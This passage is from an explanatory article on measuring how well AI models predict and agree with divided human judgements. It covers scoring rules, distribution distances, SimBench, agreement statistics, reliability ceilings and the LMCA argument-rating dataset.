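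However, the labels on the scale might explain some of those errors. The labels that Fournier and colleagues suggest for diagnosis, such as "very likely" for +2, describe how likely the hypothesis is after the new fact, but the task is to say how much the fact changes that likelihood. If a doctor is already nearly certain of appendicitis and then hears something irrelevant, the intended answer is 0, but "very likely" is also a true description of the hypothesis. A model that took the labels literally would look overconfident. Labels such as "much more likely", which Mehandru and colleagues use to describe the scale, avoid the ambiguity.

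Some critics of panel credit prefer to score an answer by its distance from the panel's most popular or average answer. The table applies five scoring rules to the example with 18 panel members.

| Rule | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel credit | 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from the most popular answer | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Distance from the average answer | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
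| Mean of the first two rules | 1 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Most popular answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An examinee who answers −1 here scores high under the distance rules and low under panel credit. In practice, the choice among the first four rules made little difference when Goos and colleagues scored 56 students by all five, against a panel of 16 surgeons. Reliability, which is how consistently the questions in a test rank the same people on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.75 for panel credit to 0.79 for distance from the average. Counting only the most popular answer was the least reliable rule, at 0.68, so the minority answers do seem to carry information.

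Distance rules avoid the strange result where both sides of a split panel score higher than the middle, but they can fail in the opposite way. If half a panel answers −2 and half +2, the average is 0. An examinee who answers 0, meaning that the fact makes no difference, then gets full marks for an answer that no expert chose.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

All of these rules score one answer at a time. To test whether a model knows how opinion is divided, a benchmark has to compare the model's whole distribution of responses with people's.

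The simplest measure is total variation distance (TVD). Take the difference between the two shares for each option, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here P is the human distribution and Q is the model's distribution. The result is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one into the other, so it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

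In the street example, the residents' shares, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", are 35, 25, 10, 20 and 10%. Model A, which always answers "support", differs from them by 35, 75, 10, 20 and 10 percentage points. These add up to 150, and half of that gives a distance of 0.75. Model B, whose shares are 30, 30, 15, 15 and 10%, is only 0.10 away. An even spread, with 20% on each option, requires no knowledge of the town and is 0.20 away, much closer than Model A.

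Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. A model that always answered "strongly oppose" would be 0.90 away from the residents, not much further than Model A, although it badly misrepresents the residents' views. Earth mover's distance accounts for the order by measuring the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to match the residents' distribution. Model A is 1.15 steps away, and the model that always answers "strongly oppose" is 2.55 steps away. The measure makes sense only if the options have an order and the steps between them are roughly equal, so it would not suit a choice among five different street layouts.

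Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × ln(p/q) over the options. It heavily penalizes a model for ruling out answers that people give, so it is infinite for Model A, which assigns zero probability to four answers that residents chose.

| Distance from the residents | Model A | Model B | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
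| Earth mover's distance, in steps | 1.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | 0.03 | 0.11 |

A single infinite score makes the average over many questions infinite. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small amount to every option's share, but then the result depends on how much they add. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure, stays finite because it compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two. All these measures give the same order here. They are more likely to give different orders when two models are wrong in different ways, for instance when one misses a small minority and the other gets every share slightly wrong.

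### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

A hundred residents give a hundred answers, but a model is a single system. Researchers have to decide what counts as its distribution.

Evaluators can read a model's distribution of answers from its token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the options are lettered A to E and the prompt stops just where the answer should begin, the probabilities of those five letters form a distribution. This takes only one query, but it requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict. It also captures only the first thing the model would write, so it leaves out any reasoning the model would normally do before answering.

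Repeated sampling works with any model. Researchers ask the same question many times and count the replies, as in the invented example of Models A and B. Small samples are noisy, though. Suppose a model's chances of giving each answer exactly matched the residents' shares. After 20 runs, its observed answers would typically still be about 0.17 away from the residents' in total variation distance, almost as far as the even spread. Reducing this to about 0.03 would take roughly 500 runs per question, and a benchmark may have thousands of questions.

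The third way is to ask the model for the percentages directly, for example, "What share of residents would choose each option?" *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared such stated percentages with token probabilities. The stated percentages were consistently and substantially closer to the human distributions for instruction-tuned models, which are text predictors given extra training to follow requests.

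That is a good reason to ask for percentages if the aim is to predict what people will say. But percentages measure something different from the other two methods. Model A might recommend "support" every time but, when asked about the town, estimate the shares at 34, 26, 12, 18 and 10. That estimate is 0.03 from the truth, closer than anything in Model B's replies. Repeated sampling alone would show Model A's fixed recommendation and miss its ability to estimate how the residents divide.

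### SimBench

The largest benchmark of this kind is SimBench, which Hu and colleagues built from 20 existing datasets. The datasets include opinion surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires, ratings of jokes, and ChaosNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with a hundred answers each. Participants came from more than 130 countries. Every question is multiple choice and in English. The prompt describes the group whose answers the model should predict, such as American workers on a particular online platform. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases about each dataset's participants as a whole, and the other has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

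The score compares the model's distance from the human distribution P with the distance of an even spread:

score = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) ÷ TVD(P, even spread))

A perfect prediction scores 100. A prediction only as good as an even spread scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The formula divides by zero when people's answers are evenly split, and it produces huge negative scores when they are almost evenly split. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate their published scores by dividing by the even spread's average distance from people's answers across the whole dataset.

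They tested 45 models, using token probabilities for base models (raw text predictors) and stated percentages for the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.6 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Within each family of models, larger versions generally did better.

The leading models date from early 2025, and several generations have followed, so the score of 40.8 is a poor estimate of what models can do now. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. If that relationship has held, current models should do considerably better on SimBench. But a correlation among eight models is weak support for a forecast, and the skill SimBench measures may not improve as fast as general knowledge.

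Average scores also hide large differences between topics. The models were best at ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse at predicting what people would choose in a gamble or a moral dilemma. On manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies and the funniness of jokes, even the best models often did worse than an even spread. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable and truthful makes it harder for them to represent people who aren't. On the same questions, the models also did worse at predicting specific groups than the general population. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are and about 1 point for men and women. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ, so these drops are probably close to the worst case.

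### Consensus and division

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on questions sorted by how divided people were. They measured division by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. On questions with a strong consensus, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the tuned models did worse than the base models. The street question has an entropy of 0.93, well within the range where the tuned models did worse.

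Their explanation is that the two kinds of training reward different things. A base model learns to predict text written by millions of different people. Training penalizes it heavily whenever it gives a low probability to something somebody wrote, so it learns to cover the whole range of what people write. Instruction tuning rewards replies that people rate highly, and a model can do very well by finding one kind of reply that scores well and giving it every time.

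This is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The base models supplied token probabilities while the tuned models stated percentages, so some of the difference could come from the method. Also, a model that spreads its guesses evenly across the answers will do well on questions that divide people and badly on questions with a consensus, so the base models' advantage may reflect such guessing as well as knowledge of how people disagree.

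Hu and colleagues estimate statistically that, across the mix of questions in SimBench, tuning adds about 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and takes away about 1.7 points by making the predictions too narrow. The balance could be different on a benchmark made up entirely of divisive questions.

They also compared two ways of training the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B. General instruction tuning brought its score to 16.6. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments, scored only 8.5 but kept more of the base model's ability to predict divided opinion. Nobody had yet combined the two strengths.

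Reasoning at length did not help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when the prompt told it to think step by step. The score of o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned for longer, and DeepSeek-V3's barely changed. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to work out what a sensible person should answer, whereas many people answer by rule of thumb.

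This fits the results on emergency cases, where GPT-5.2 did equally well with and without extended reasoning. Extra reasoning time, which helps so much in mathematics, brought little or no improvement on these tasks. Neither experiment shows that reasoning training makes a model worse at predicting how people disagree. SimBench compares the same model reasoning more and reasoning less, so it doesn't measure any change that the training itself may have caused.

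### The street question scored both ways

We can apply both kinds of rule to the example of the town's main street, with the hundred residents as the panel. "Strongly support" is the most popular answer, with 35 residents, so it earns a panel credit of 1. "Support" earns 25/35, or 0.71, "oppose" earns 0.57, and "neutral" and "strongly oppose" earn 0.29 each. Model A therefore gets 0.71 every time, and Model B's replies average about 0.67.

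The SimBench formula gives a very different result for this one question. Model A's distance of 0.75 is almost four times the even spread's 0.20, so its score is 100 × (1 − 0.75/0.20), or −275. Model B's distance is half the even spread's, so it scores 50. The table adds two more invented models, one that always answers "strongly support" and one whose replies match the residents' shares exactly.

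| Rule | Model A | Model B | Always "strongly support" | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel credit | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SimBench formula | −275 | 50 | −225 | 100 |

The size of the negative scores depends on the baseline. If the street question belonged to a dataset in which the even spread was 0.40 away from people's answers on average, the method used for the published SimBench scores would give Model A −88 and Model B 75, leaving their order unchanged.

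The exact match loses to Model A on panel credit, and no model can beat one that repeats the most popular answer. Panel credit scores each reply on whether it is defensible, using popularity as the sign of that, so a reply that many residents would give counts as good however often the model repeats it. The SimBench formula measures how well the model predicts the way people's answers divide. By that measure, a model that gives the same popular answer every time misses the answers of two thirds of the town.

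A benchmark for medical advice has good reason to use something like panel credit, because a patient gets one recommendation and wants it to be one that competent doctors would support. A council that wants to know what to expect at a public meeting needs a model that accurately predicts the distribution of opinions, and researchers should ask that model for the percentage of people who hold each view.

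However, popularity is a rough guide to what is defensible. Under panel credit, a neutral answer about the street closure gets half as much credit as an answer opposing it, only because fewer residents were undecided. Someone who read all the evidence and found it evenly balanced would score 0.29.

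## What agreement between a model and a group means

In many benchmarks, a model rates items, such as arguments or chatbot replies, and researchers report how closely its ratings agree with people's. A result such as "83% agreement" or "a correlation of 0.80" is hard to interpret without knowing which statistic the researchers chose, how much the people agree with one another, and what someone wants to conclude about the model.

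### What the usual statistics leave out

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the model and a person give the same rating. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews thirteen studies in which model judges agreed with medical experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Percent agreement doesn't correct for agreement that would arise by chance. If 95 of 100 arguments are sound, a model that calls every argument sound without reading any will agree with a careful reader on 95 of them.

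Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often both raters would agree if they used each rating as often as they do now, but without looking at the items. In this invented example, a person and a model check two sets of 100 arguments for fatal flaws.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a flaw | 46 | 1 |
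| Only the person finds a flaw | 4 | 4 |
| Only the model finds a flaw | 4 | 4 |
| Neither finds a flaw | 46 | 91 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.16 |

In the skewed set, each of them calls 95 arguments sound, so they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance alone (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The observed agreement of 92% is barely higher.

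Such gaps occur in practice. Three experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed on 92.6% of their labels, but their kappa was 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct". Researchers often call this a paradox of kappa and turn to other statistics, such as PABAK, which was 0.853 for the same experts. But with two categories, PABAK is twice the agreement rate, minus 1, so it would give 0.90 to the model that labels every argument in the skewed set "sound".

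A low kappa on a skewed set is better read as a sign that the set has too few of the rare items. The skewed set contains only five arguments that the person thinks are flawed, and kappa would have doubled to 0.33 if the model had found one more of them. Five cases are too few to show whether the model recognizes flaws. But sometimes the disagreement on the rare cases is real. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models almost never applied a certain label, so their percent agreement was high, but they disagreed about which answers deserved it. The best remedy is to add more of the rare items and publish the full table of counts.

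Percent agreement and ordinary kappa also treat a near miss like a complete contradiction. On a five-level scale, a model judge in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gave exactly the experts' score on only 66.7% of items. Its weighted kappa with the experts, which avoids this problem, was 0.84, within the 0.74 to 0.90 range for pairs of experts.

Kang and Mussmann propose weighting errors by the size of the majority, which can also change a model's measured error rate. A simple classifier of toxic comments got 5.3% of comments wrong, but those errors made up only 1.8% of the total weight because most were on comments that had divided the annotators.

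Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings and can weight disagreements by their size. But it measures agreement across the whole group, so it can be fairly high even when the model agrees with none of the people. If researchers add a model to five people, for example, ten of the 15 pairs of raters contain only people.

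Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the arguments matches the people's, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't depend on the level of the ratings, so a model that rates every argument 20 points too high can still score 1. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also unaffected by such shifts, and by whether the model uses the whole scale or only part of it.

A model's ratings can correlate with people's even if they understate how strong an association is. For *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person as having, say, "a chiseled jawline". The 16 models they tested mostly answered between 3 and 5 and used 6 and 7 less than people did, so they understated how strong the associations were. Instruction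 tuning generally brought open models' ratings closer in size to people's but didn't consistently improve the correlation.

### How well a perfect model could do

Noisy human ratings limit the correlation that even a perfect model can achieve with them. This limit follows from treating each rating as the sum of a true value and an error, where the true value is the average that a whole population of similar raters would give. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) applies this model of rating to programs that grade essays.

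The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance (a measure of spread) that comes from differences in true value. It is also the correlation we would expect between two raters. If reliability is 0.6 and we scale one rater's ratings to have a variance of 1, true values contribute 0.6 of that variance and errors contribute 0.4.

1. Averaging five raters leaves the contribution of the true values at 0.6 but divides the error variance by five, giving 0.08. The mean rating has a variance of 0.68 and a reliability of 0.6/0.68, or 0.88.
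2. A perfect model reproduces the true values. It shares a variance of 0.6 with the mean, and dividing this by the two standard deviations, √0.6 and √0.68, gives a correlation of 0.94. This is the square root of the mean's reliability.
3. A single person makes errors too. That person's expected correlation with the mean of five other people is √(0.6 × 0.88), or 0.73.

A model with a correlation of 0.80 therefore beats the typical person but is still well short of the ceiling. Dividing 0.80 by 0.94 gives an estimated correlation of 0.85 between the model and the true values. For one person, that correlation is √0.6, or 0.77.

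Researchers sometimes use a lower number as the ceiling. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses the correlation between two independent panels, which in this example would be 0.88. According to Uto's derivation, that correlation is the reliability of a panel's mean, and the ceiling is its square root, about 0.94. A model could therefore score 0.90, above the supposed ceiling. Agreement between two individual raters is an even worse estimate of the ceiling. Uto simulated 1,000 essays on a scale from 0 to 10, with two raters whose errors had a standard deviation of 3 points. The raters' scores had a weighted kappa of only 0.48 with each other, but a program that gave every essay its true score reached 0.80 against their average.

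The number of raters matters most when individual ratings are very noisy. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), the estimated reliability of one person's rating was only 0.138. The highest correlation a model could reach with the average rating would be 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. A correlation of 0.35 would therefore be close to the maximum with one rating per image but poor with twenty.

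A single ceiling for a whole benchmark can also hide differences between kinds of items. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from the spread of ratings on each item, which allows some items to be noisier than others. It recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. Cumlin tested a program that rates the sound quality of speech.

| Recordings | Program's correlation with people | Estimated ceiling |
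|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 |

Some of the drop on the harder recordings comes from noisier human ratings, but the program also falls further below the ceiling, so it is worse at them too.

Models can be noisy too. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that model judges often give the same text different scores on different runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) adjusts the ceiling for this by taking the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. If two runs of a model correlate at 0.8, the ceiling for a single run in the example falls from 0.94 to 0.84. Averaging several runs recovers most of that drop, so evaluators should say whether they scored one run or an average.

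### When raters share a bias

The calculation assumes that raters' errors are unrelated, in which case they cancel out as the panel grows. If all the raters make the same mistake, averaging doesn't remove it, and the formula counts it as part of the true value.

Suppose five philosophers rate arguments, and all of them mark down arguments written in an unfamiliar style. Of the 0.6 they share, 0.4 comes from the quality of the arguments and 0.2 from their dislike of the style, which is unrelated to quality. The philosophers agree with one another as much as before, so the estimated ceiling is still 0.94. A model that also marks down the unfamiliar style can reach that ceiling. A model that judged quality perfectly would score only √(0.4/0.68), or 0.77, and would rank below the model at 0.80. Adding philosophers from the same tradition would never raise its score above 0.82.

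A ceiling of this kind, like the one Cooper and colleagues estimate for their argument ratings, is the limit on how well a model can predict what similar raters would say. It does not measure whether those raters are right.

If five raters talk before rating, their scores may be nearly identical, and the estimated ceiling will then be close to 1, even though another five might have agreed on a different view. To check for this, a benchmark builder needs a second panel that has had no contact with the first. Raters from another tradition or profession would also help expose a shared bias, although a difference between the two groups doesn't show which one is biased.

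### Comparing a model with one rater at a time

To compare a model fairly with a person, researchers have to leave that person's ratings out of the standard. In the example with a reliability of 0.6, a rater's correlation with the mean of a panel of five is 0.82 if the panel includes that rater, but the correlation with the mean of the other four is 0.72. If the researchers used the first figure, a model at 0.80 would wrongly appear worse than the typical person.

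Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a test of whether a model can replace human raters. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, measure how well that rater and the model each agree with the remaining raters.
2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
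3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because people cost more than models. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for online workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than the rater's reduced share.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

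Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, but the results show how misleading plain accuracy can be. GPT-4o passed on a task about how pairs of words are related, even though it matched the majority on only 38% of items. Pairs of human raters had agreed on just 33% of those items. When comparing chatbot conversations, where pairs of raters had agreed on 66% of items, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% but failed.

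A model can pass even if it is worse than the people it is compared with. Suppose a model agrees with the other raters better than an expert does on 15% of items, worse on 25% and equally well on the rest. With the allowance of 0.2 and enough items, the model still wins the comparison. The allowance is largest for experts because their time is expensive, but mistakes often do the most harm on expert tasks. A builder who cares mainly about quality can set the allowance to zero.

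The test is also harder to pass when people disagree a lot, because the remaining raters then provide an unstable standard. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a failure may be a sign of unclear guidelines or unsuitable raters, and they recommend other methods for inherently subjective tasks. For ill-structured questions, a failure on an item that divides raters may therefore be weak evidence about the model.

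### Ratings that people would also have accepted

All these methods treat a person's rating as their full opinion, but often the person thought two ratings were reasonable and had to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines "rating indeterminacy" as when more than one rating of an item is reasonable. It compares forced-choice ratings, where the rater picks one option, with "response sets", where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

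For example, a hundred people read a chatbot's reply about the street closure and say whether it is one-sided. Forty answer yes and sixty answer no. If half of those who said no would also have accepted yes, then 70 people think "one-sided" is a reasonable description. A model judge that answers yes in 40% of its runs exactly matches the split in people's forced choices. But if it never accepts yes when it has answered no, it rates "one-sided" as reasonable in only 40% of its runs. Under a policy of holding back replies that at least half of people think could reasonably be called one-sided, this reply would be held back if the policy used the people's ratings, but not if it used the model's.

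Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters for choosing a judge. They asked nine commercial models to rate items in both formats on 11 tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so they simulated the human response sets. They varied the chance that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, over the range observed in the models.

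They then picked the best judge by each of several agreement statistics and tested it on two practical jobs, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs have some property. Judges selected with the standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a common measure of distance between distributions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing the wrong judge added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

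These are some of the worst cases. On another task, Cohen's kappa picked the right judge. On average, the best forced-choice statistic did almost as well as response sets until the chance of a hidden second answer reached about 20 to 30%. The simulation doesn't show how often real people hold back a second answer. The rate for models ranged from 10% to 53% on the fluency task alone, and the rate for people may fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

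The remedy takes fairly little work. Builders can add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or let raters mark every rating they consider reasonable (a "response set"). For existing data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both a single rating and a response set for each item in a small subset. In their simulations, 100 such pairs were enough to choose judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets.

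### What people conclude from agreement

People use agreement to support four claims: that a model predicts a group's answers, that it could replace one of the group's members, that it reasons as the group does, and that it judges well. A correlation may be good evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for another.

Prediction is the easiest to establish because it requires only agreement. The main danger is that the model has memorised the results. Published surveys and rating datasets, and news reports about them, can end up in a model's training data, and benchmarks such as SimBench reuse existing datasets. Calderon and colleagues raise this concern about two well-known datasets in their own experiments. To reduce the risk, they mostly used recent and little-known datasets, and one that is available only on request.

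A model that has memorised last year's survey of the town could reproduce the residents' answers perfectly and still fail to predict their answers to a new question. The best check is a survey that was unpublished when the model's training ended. Repeating old questions makes this check weaker, because opinions often change slowly and a memorised answer may still be nearly right. New questions, or old ones on which opinion has since changed, test the model better. Rewording a question can also expose a model that depends on the exact text, though a model may still match the reworded question to a memorised result.

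Before replacing one member of a group with a model, researchers need to compare the model with individual members, as in the alternative annotator test, and check where its errors fall. In the study by Wan and colleagues, models agreed with people less well about men than about women, a difference that an overall average would hide. Replacing several members can also remove minority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under the alternative annotator test always gives the majority's answer. A benchmark panel made of five copies of that judge would be unanimous on every question. Before replacing a panel, researchers should check that the models reproduce the mix of answers as well as the most common one.

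Agreement is poor evidence that a model reasons as people do, because very different methods can give the same ratings. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) compared automatic fluency scores with ratings from about 80 trained people who had listened to English learners. A formula based mainly on pauses and speaking speed, which does not use what the learners said, correlated at 0.76 with the average rating, compared with about 0.62 for a single rater. Adding a language model's judgement of the transcript raised the correlation to 0.82, which was better than 81% of the individual raters.

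To support a claim about reasoning, researchers can change a consideration that matters to people and see whether the model's rating changes as theirs does. They can also change something irrelevant, which should not affect either rating. A model that agrees with people on the original items may not agree with them on the changed ones. In one study covered by the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 on altered versions of them. Asking the model for its reasons also helps, as long as someone checks that those reasons affect its ratings.

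Showing that a model judges well requires evidence from outside the group. If agreement is the only measure, a model that is wiser than its raters loses points for disagreeing with them, like the model whose ratings didn't reflect the philosophers' dislike of an unfamiliar style. A foolish model also disagrees with its raters, though, so someone has to examine the disagreements before excusing a low score.

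*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with specialists, using hospital records from Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists diagnosed 300 cases, and their diagnoses became the standard for scoring the models. The researchers then gave the two most senior panels the 20 cases on which the original panels and the models' consensus disagreed most. The results suggest that the models' consensus was better than the original panels' diagnoses on these cases. If so, the benchmark had marked some good diagnoses as wrong.

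Twenty cases chosen for extreme disagreement can't show how often this happens. The senior panels also saw both diagnoses before deciding, so a persuasive explanation could have influenced them. A stronger design would hide which diagnosis came from the models and include some cases where the models and the first panel agreed, since both could have been wrong. Later tests or the patient's recovery would be even better evidence.

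No senior panel can settle a conflict of values like the dispute about the street. If a model's answer differs from the view of most residents, researchers can check its facts and consistency, and ask people on both sides whether it describes their concerns fairly. An answer that does well on all three checks is defensible, even if few residents agree with it. Showing that it is wiser than the residents' own view would still require an argument about values.

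## Rating the reasoning instead of the verdict

The shopkeeper and the parent may never agree about the main street, but they can agree that some arguments about it are bad. Suppose a councillor says that trade will rise because it rose in the next town after a similar closure. If someone points out that the next town opened a large car park in the same month, both can see that this weakens the councillor's case, whatever they want for the street. Several benchmarks use judgements like this to test whether a model can tell good reasoning from bad, while leaving open which conclusion is right.

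### Why an argument can be easier to judge than its conclusion

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) make the case for this approach in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They focus on "conceptual" questions, which include most of philosophy. These questions have no true answer that anyone can look up and no accepted method for settling them, but people can make progress on them by weighing arguments.

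Their example is a debate about utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's wellbeing. Alice proposes it. Bob could object that people's moral intuitions, such as those about pushing someone in front of a trolley to save five others, seem to depend on more than consequences. Or he could object that the theory has problems when the amounts of wellbeing are infinite. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is correct, but people on both sides could agree that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to rebut. They could also agree that the second would hardly matter if Alice had limited her claim to finite cases.

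The evidence for this view is mostly informal. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mainly teach arguments. Cooper and colleagues also found a case in their data where raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was right but, after discussion, largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

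Raters can never fully separate the quality of the reasoning from the verdict. If a position depends on God's existence and the critique simply denies that God exists, a rater has to take a side to score the critique. Raters also have to decide how much background knowledge to use. For example, one position in the dataset is that selecting for a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, roughly the idea that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Many people find these views intuitive, but philosophers have raised well-known problems for them, and a rater who counts those problems will score the critique lower. Cooper and colleagues tried to strike a balance in such cases but did not always agree on where it lay.

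### How LMCA rates an argument

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, maintain the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset. By August 2026 it had 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include decision theory, ethics, politics and risks from advanced AI. The dataset paper describes an earlier version with 951 critiques, about half of which language models had written. The positions came from books, students' philosophy essays, blogs and other sources.

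An expert reads a position and a critique, without seeing where the critique came from, and gives seven numbers between 0 and 1. Rating a short pair takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true |
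| Clarity | A careful reader can work out exactly what the argument is |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique bears on the position |
| Single issue | The critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is good in other ways |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position's credibility that the critique removes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of one third. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is one sixth. Raters often disagree about how to divide the credit between centrality and strength, so the researchers use only the product when they score models.

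The rubric also rules out some easy ways to score well. A critique of mind–body dualism gets no credit for strength for reporting that most philosophers reject the theory. A critique that only complains that a position doesn't justify its claims should generally get none either. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers the correctness score but usually not the strength score, because the good argument still weakens the position.

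One position in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what somebody believes, and anyone could accept it while denying that Bertie has any such duty. Another critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since Aunt Dahlia's beliefs can't all be true unless her moral beliefs are. It got 0.95, 1 and 1.

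The near-zero scores for the first critique look right whatever someone thinks about facts and values. The top marks for the second are more open to dispute, because a defender could insist that the second premise just describes how reliable Aunt Dahlia is. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, gave the first critique 0.9. It identified the premise as being about a belief but accepted the objection anyway. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought.

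### From ratings to a score

Epoch AI explains that the published LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The other six dimensions guide the raters but are not directly included in the score.

An average error would be simpler than a correlation, but a judge can lower it by hedging or by giving every critique the average rating, and neither raises a correlation. If every expert rating were 0 or 1, a judge that was right 80% of the time would have a mean squared error of 0.20. It could cut this to 0.16, without judging the critiques any better, by answering 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0 and 1. Most critiques in the dataset are also weak, with an average overall rating of a little over 0.3. Only a few of the leading models of 2025 had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a judge that gave every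 critique that average.

A model can still use style as a shortcut when the score is a correlation. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. A model that could only recognise who had written a critique would therefore earn part of the score.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The decision theory questions make up 20%, as does ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling at about 85 for LMCA and 100 for the other two parts, so the index has an estimated ceiling of 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6, give or take 2.1. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later and are not in these results.

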